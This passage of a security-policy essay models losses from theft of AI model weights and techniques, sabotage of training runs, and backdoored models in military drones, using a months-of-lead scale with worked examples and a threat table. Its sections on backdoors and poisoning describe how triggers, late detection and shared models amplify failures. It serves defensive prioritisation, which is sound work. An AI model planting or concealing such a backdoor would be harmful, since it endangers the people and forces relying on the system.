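Direct harm means harm that results when someone misuses a stolen model or a corrupted model fails in use. A shift of one month that lasts for one month counts as one point. If the shift grows or shrinks over time, the formula uses its average size.

Three invented cases, with all inputs assumed, show how the measure works. The totals exclude direct harm and give the loss if the attack succeeds, before multiplying by the chance of success.

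### Stolen weights

Assume that a rival is four months behind, steals the leader's best model, and can run it but can't build on it. On the day of the theft the rival has a model that it would otherwise have had in four months. A month later its own engineers are only three months away from an equally good one, and after four months they have built it. The gain has fallen steadily from four months to zero, so it averaged two months over four:

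½ × 4 × 4 = 8 points

If the rival needs a month to get the model running, the gain starts at three months and the total falls to 4.5.

The size of the gap matters more, because a larger gap makes the gain both bigger and longer-lasting. A rival eight months behind would gain 32 points, four times as many. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to 12 months. A gap in that range would produce a gain of 18 to 72 points.

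The thief may also find an unreleased model, which The Cipher Brief considers the greater danger. If that model is three months ahead of the released models, a rival four months behind the released models initially gains seven months, and the total triples to 24.5 points.

### A stolen insight

Now assume that the rival steals a training technique that cuts the computing power it needs by a factor of 1.25. If ordinary progress halves those needs every eight months, the rival would have got the same saving from other improvements after:

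8 × log₂(1.25) ≈ 2.6 months

Unlike the stolen model, the technique also helps with later models. If the rival would otherwise have gone 12 months without it, the total is about 31 points, nearly four times the total for weights with a four-month gap. The weights become the bigger loss once the gap exceeds about eight months.

The total drops sharply, to about 10 points, if another laboratory publishes an equivalent method after four months, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models.

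The eight-month figure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use is based on data that end in 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published an eight-month estimate in 2024, with a range of about 5 to 14 months. The technique saves 1.6 months at the low end of that range and 4.5 months at the high end.

Newer estimates don't agree on a single rate. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that better methods were cutting computing needs about fourfold a year, or by half every six months. Gundlach and colleagues found later that year that much of the measured progress depends on the size of the model. For example, the switch to the transformer saved far more computing power in large models than in small ones. A rival with only enough chips to train small models may therefore gain less from a stolen technique than its inventor did.

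A further complication is that a rival's chips usually increase in number as its methods improve. Anthropic illustrates its threshold with a developer whose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year. Together they multiply its effective computing power, meaning what its chips can achieve with the best current methods, by nine. If AI doubled the rate of progress, the yearly factor would be about 81. The same stolen technique is worth fewer months the faster everything else improves:

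| Assumed growth in the rival's effective computing power | Time saved | Total if the technique stays out of reach for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times a year (needs halve every eight months, no new chips) | 2.6 months | 31 points |
| 4 times a year (needs halve every six months, no new chips) | 1.9 months | 23 points |
| 9 times a year (better methods and more chips) | 1.2 months | 15 points |
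| 81 times a year (progress doubled) | 0.6 months | 7 points |

Under export controls on chips, a stolen technique would save the rival more months, because the rival would need longer to get the same improvement by adding hardware. The controls therefore make techniques a more attractive target, though this doesn't mean that they help the rival.

It is also unclear which row will apply. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

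### A corrupted training run

In the third case, someone tampers with a developer's training run. With a recent checkpoint that it knows to be clean, the developer loses two weeks. Without one, it loses three months. Suppose that it doesn't make up the lost time for a year:

with a clean checkpoint: 0.46 × 12 ≈ 5.5 points

without one: 3 × 12 = 36 points

If it caught up gradually over the year instead, both totals would halve. If it had an 80 per cent chance of finding a clean checkpoint, the average loss would be about 11.6 points, mostly from the one in five cases where the search failed.

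These figures measure the developer's loss, which may be larger than its country's. Mathur reports that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the second-best company were a month behind the victim, it would take over as leader, and the national lead would shrink by one month instead of three, a loss of 12 points. The victim's competitors can't limit the loss from a theft in this way, because the rival keeps what it took however well they do.

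An attack that only takes a public chatbot offline might score zero, since it wouldn't necessarily delay anyone's next model. The only damage would be direct harm to users.

### Chances and the price of protection

The totals still have to be multiplied by the chance of success, and nobody has good figures for that, so it is more useful to ask how different the chances would have to be to change the order. With a four-month gap, weight theft would have to be almost four times as likely to succeed as theft of the technique to matter as much. RAND's finding that insights are harder to guard suggests that theft of the technique may be the more likely to succeed.

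A threat with a high total doesn't necessarily deserve the most money, because the defence against it may be expensive or may not work. Keeping a clean checkpoint is a cheap defence. It reduces the loss from a corrupted run by about 30 points, so even if the chance of such an attack is only 1 per cent a year, the checkpoint is worth about 0.3 points. A 19-hour delay that lasted for a year would lose about as much, but copying the necessary files takes only a few hours and needn't stop the training.

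Stronger protection for weights can cost far more. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve safety and security. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a delay to the model's release, while Mathur says that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January. The company has also built restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. If the six weeks put it behind for a year, the cost would be:

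1.4 × 12 ≈ 17 points

With a nine-month gap, a theft of weights causes a loss of about 40 points. For this threat alone to justify the delay, the new measures would have to lower the chance of theft by about 41 percentage points. With a four-month gap, this threat alone could not justify the delay, because even a certain theft would cause a loss of only 8 points.

But that comparison is too harsh on Anthropic, because its delay was also for work on alignment and preventing misuse, and better security could protect later models too. The United States would also lose less of its lead if other American developers kept going. The calculation does show why Congress was right to make the defence secretary count delay as a drawback of security measures, since measures that slow every training run can use up the lead they were supposed to protect.

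### Stolen weights that speed up research

The first case assumed that the thief couldn't build on the stolen model. Suppose instead that the model doubles the speed of the rival's research, which is roughly the rate in Anthropic's threshold. The rival is again four months behind and has enough chips to use the model this way.

Its engineers now do four months of work in two, so they catch up with the stolen model after two months instead of four. Without the theft, they would have built an equivalent model in month four and enjoyed the doubled speed only from then on. The theft has therefore put them two months ahead of where they would have been, and that gain doesn't fade:

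first two months: average gain of 3 × 2 = 6 points

next ten months: gain of 2 × 10 = 20 points

The total over a year is 26 points, compared with 8 for a model that didn't help with research. The total keeps rising after the first year unless something else slows the rival down. This supports the developers' decision to ask for stronger protection when a model can automate research. But the result depends heavily on how much the model is assumed to speed up research. If it made research only 25 per cent faster, the lasting gain would be 0.8 months.

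### Harm that months can't measure

A backdoor in a weapon's AI model might never change how far one country leads the other in AI. The model trains on schedule, passes its tests and enters service, so judging the threat by its effect on that lead gives it no weight until someone uses the trigger. The victim then loses lives or territory, and later progress in AI does not reverse those losses.

Average losses also don't show the risk of everything failing at once. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of failing in battle. It should expect about 20 failures and will almost never see more than 40. Now suppose the drones are otherwise perfectly reliable but share a backdoor that the enemy has a 2 per cent chance of triggering across the fleet. The average is still 20 failures, but the army will lose either no drones or all 1,000. It can cover 20 independent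 failures by sending spares, but to survive a fleet-wide failure it needs a different system in reserve, preferably one built on a different model.

Civilian services have the same problem when many depend on one model. If a hospital, its insurer and its suppliers all use the same corrupted assistant, none can rely on the others to catch its mistakes.

People may also stop trusting systems that work. An army that found a backdoor in one model might withdraw every product built on it, including the sound ones, while engineers checked them. An enemy could get some of this effect by falsely claiming to have planted a backdoor, because it is hard to prove that a model doesn't have one.

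Late detection makes most of these losses worse. If a developer keeps weekly checkpoints for eight weeks and discovers in the tenth week that someone tampered with the run at the beginning, it has no clean copy left. The loss in the third case then grows from two weeks to three months. By then, the developer may also have used the corrupted model to write training data for the next one. Anthropic plans to try waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train future ones, according to CyberScoop. That would give its staff some time to notice a fault, but probably not enough to find a well-hidden backdoor.

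When a theft is discovered late, the rival has gained no more than it would have anyway, but the victim's government may have spent the intervening months relying on a lead it no longer had. For instance, it might have postponed an agreement with the rival because it believed it could get better terms later.

### The case for putting theft first

One successful theft from any leading company is enough to help a rival, whereas a saboteur who wants to slow a whole country has to disrupt most of its leading companies. Suppose that there are four such companies with equally good models, and that an attack on each has an independent 20 per cent chance of success:

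chance of stealing from at least one: 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 per cent

chance of sabotaging all four: 0.2⁴ = 0.16 per cent

The second figure would be much higher if the companies shared a supplier that an attacker could corrupt. Even so, theft seems the easier way to narrow a national lead.

Theft is also harder to undo than most sabotage, and a stolen model can serve many purposes. The Cipher Brief expects China would use a stolen model to strengthen its armed forces, find unknown software flaws, compete with American companies and develop its next models. It treats sabotage as a further risk.

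The case is weaker when a rival is only a few months behind or can get nearly as much from public research and distillation. No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen model weights, but this weakens the case much less because such thefts can stay hidden.

### The case for putting integrity first in military use

If an enemy steals a copy of an army's targeting model, it may learn to evade the model or build a similar one. Both are serious, but commanders can keep using their own copy while they prepare a replacement. If the enemy corrupts the model, it may fail when they need it, and they may not discover the problem until then. Theft that speeds up the enemy's AI development by a few months also matters little in a battle that lasts a week.

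Integrity also has no security levels yet like those RAND has for weights and insights. Because integrity is neglected, an extra day of work on it may achieve more than an extra day on a problem that already has a large team. The risk of sabotage will probably grow as AI companies work more closely with defence contractors, and The Cipher Brief cites these closer ties as a reason to worry.

Planting a useful backdoor is difficult because it has to survive later training and the attacker has to show the system the trigger at the right time. An army can also limit the damage by having a person approve the most dangerous actions, or by keeping an older system ready. An autonomous drone that has lost contact with its operator has neither protection, so securing it against tampering deserves more attention than securing a program that drafts supply orders.

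Theft seems the better first priority for a leading general-purpose model that a developer is still training, especially if the model can do AI research. Integrity should come first for a system that soldiers already rely on, whether or not a rival would learn from it. When a general-purpose model goes into such a system, the developer and the army may reasonably prioritize different threats. A developer could also set a separate security level for integrity.

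### Value judgements behind the single scale

A critic could say that a scale in months only looks objective, because it gives four months in peacetime the same value as four months just before a war and treats a month gained by the rival as equal to a month lost by the leader. Someone who mainly fears that another country will dominate might accept that second assumption, but someone who fears that developers will lose control of their models would not, because theft speeds up one side while sabotage slows the other down. Amodei wants the whole industry to pace its development, so he presumably doesn't regard every month of delay as a loss.

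The number of months a theft saves a rival can be a misleading measure of its seriousness. In the earlier table, when the pace of progress doubled, the stolen technique saved the rival half as much time but improved its models by the same amount. A government that counted only months would conclude that the theft had become less serious, even though its armed forces would face the same improvement in the rival's capability.

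Comparing months with deaths is harder still. Assume a 10 per cent chance of a weight theft that costs 40 points, and a 1 per cent chance that a backdoor causes a military disaster. The theft has an expected loss of 4 points, so the backdoor matters more only if the disaster is as bad as:

4 ÷ 0.01 = 400 points

That is equivalent to losing 10 months of lead for 40 months. Some officials would say that a lost battle is clearly worse, and others that a lead in AI could decide a whole war. No measurement will settle this disagreement, and building the number 400 into a formula would hide it.

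The critic's point is a good reason not to publish a single score for every threat. It doesn't rule out using months to compare one theft with another, or to decide how long to keep a checkpoint, since the harms in those comparisons are of the same kind. For other choices a defender can list the harms separately and see whether the order changes when the most uncertain input does:

| Threat | Main harm | How soon the victim notices | Can the victim undo it? | Most uncertain input |
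|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A rival gets a finished model without training it | Perhaps after months, perhaps never | No, though the copy becomes outdated | How much the model speeds up the rival's research |
| Theft of insights | A rival trains its later models more cheaply | Often never | No, though publication ends the advantage | When the rival would have found the technique itself |
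| Theft of training data | A rival saves collection costs and experts' time | Perhaps after months | No | Whether the rival could get similar data elsewhere |
| Distillation | A rival's model learns particular skills | Days to months | The developer can close accounts but can't remove the skills | How much of the rival's progress comes from it |
| Spying on users' conversations | Secrets reach an enemy | Perhaps after months | Partly, by changing passwords and plans | What the intruder read |
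| Poisoning and backdoors | A system fails when the attacker chooses | Perhaps only when it fails | Retraining can repair the model but not the harm it has done | Whether the backdoor works in real use |
| Sabotage of a training run | The developer loses time | At once for a crash, perhaps never for a slowdown | Mostly, with a clean checkpoint | When the tampering began |
| Attack on a running service | Users can't get answers | Within minutes | Usually, unless the attacker destroys data or buildings | Whether users have a substitute |
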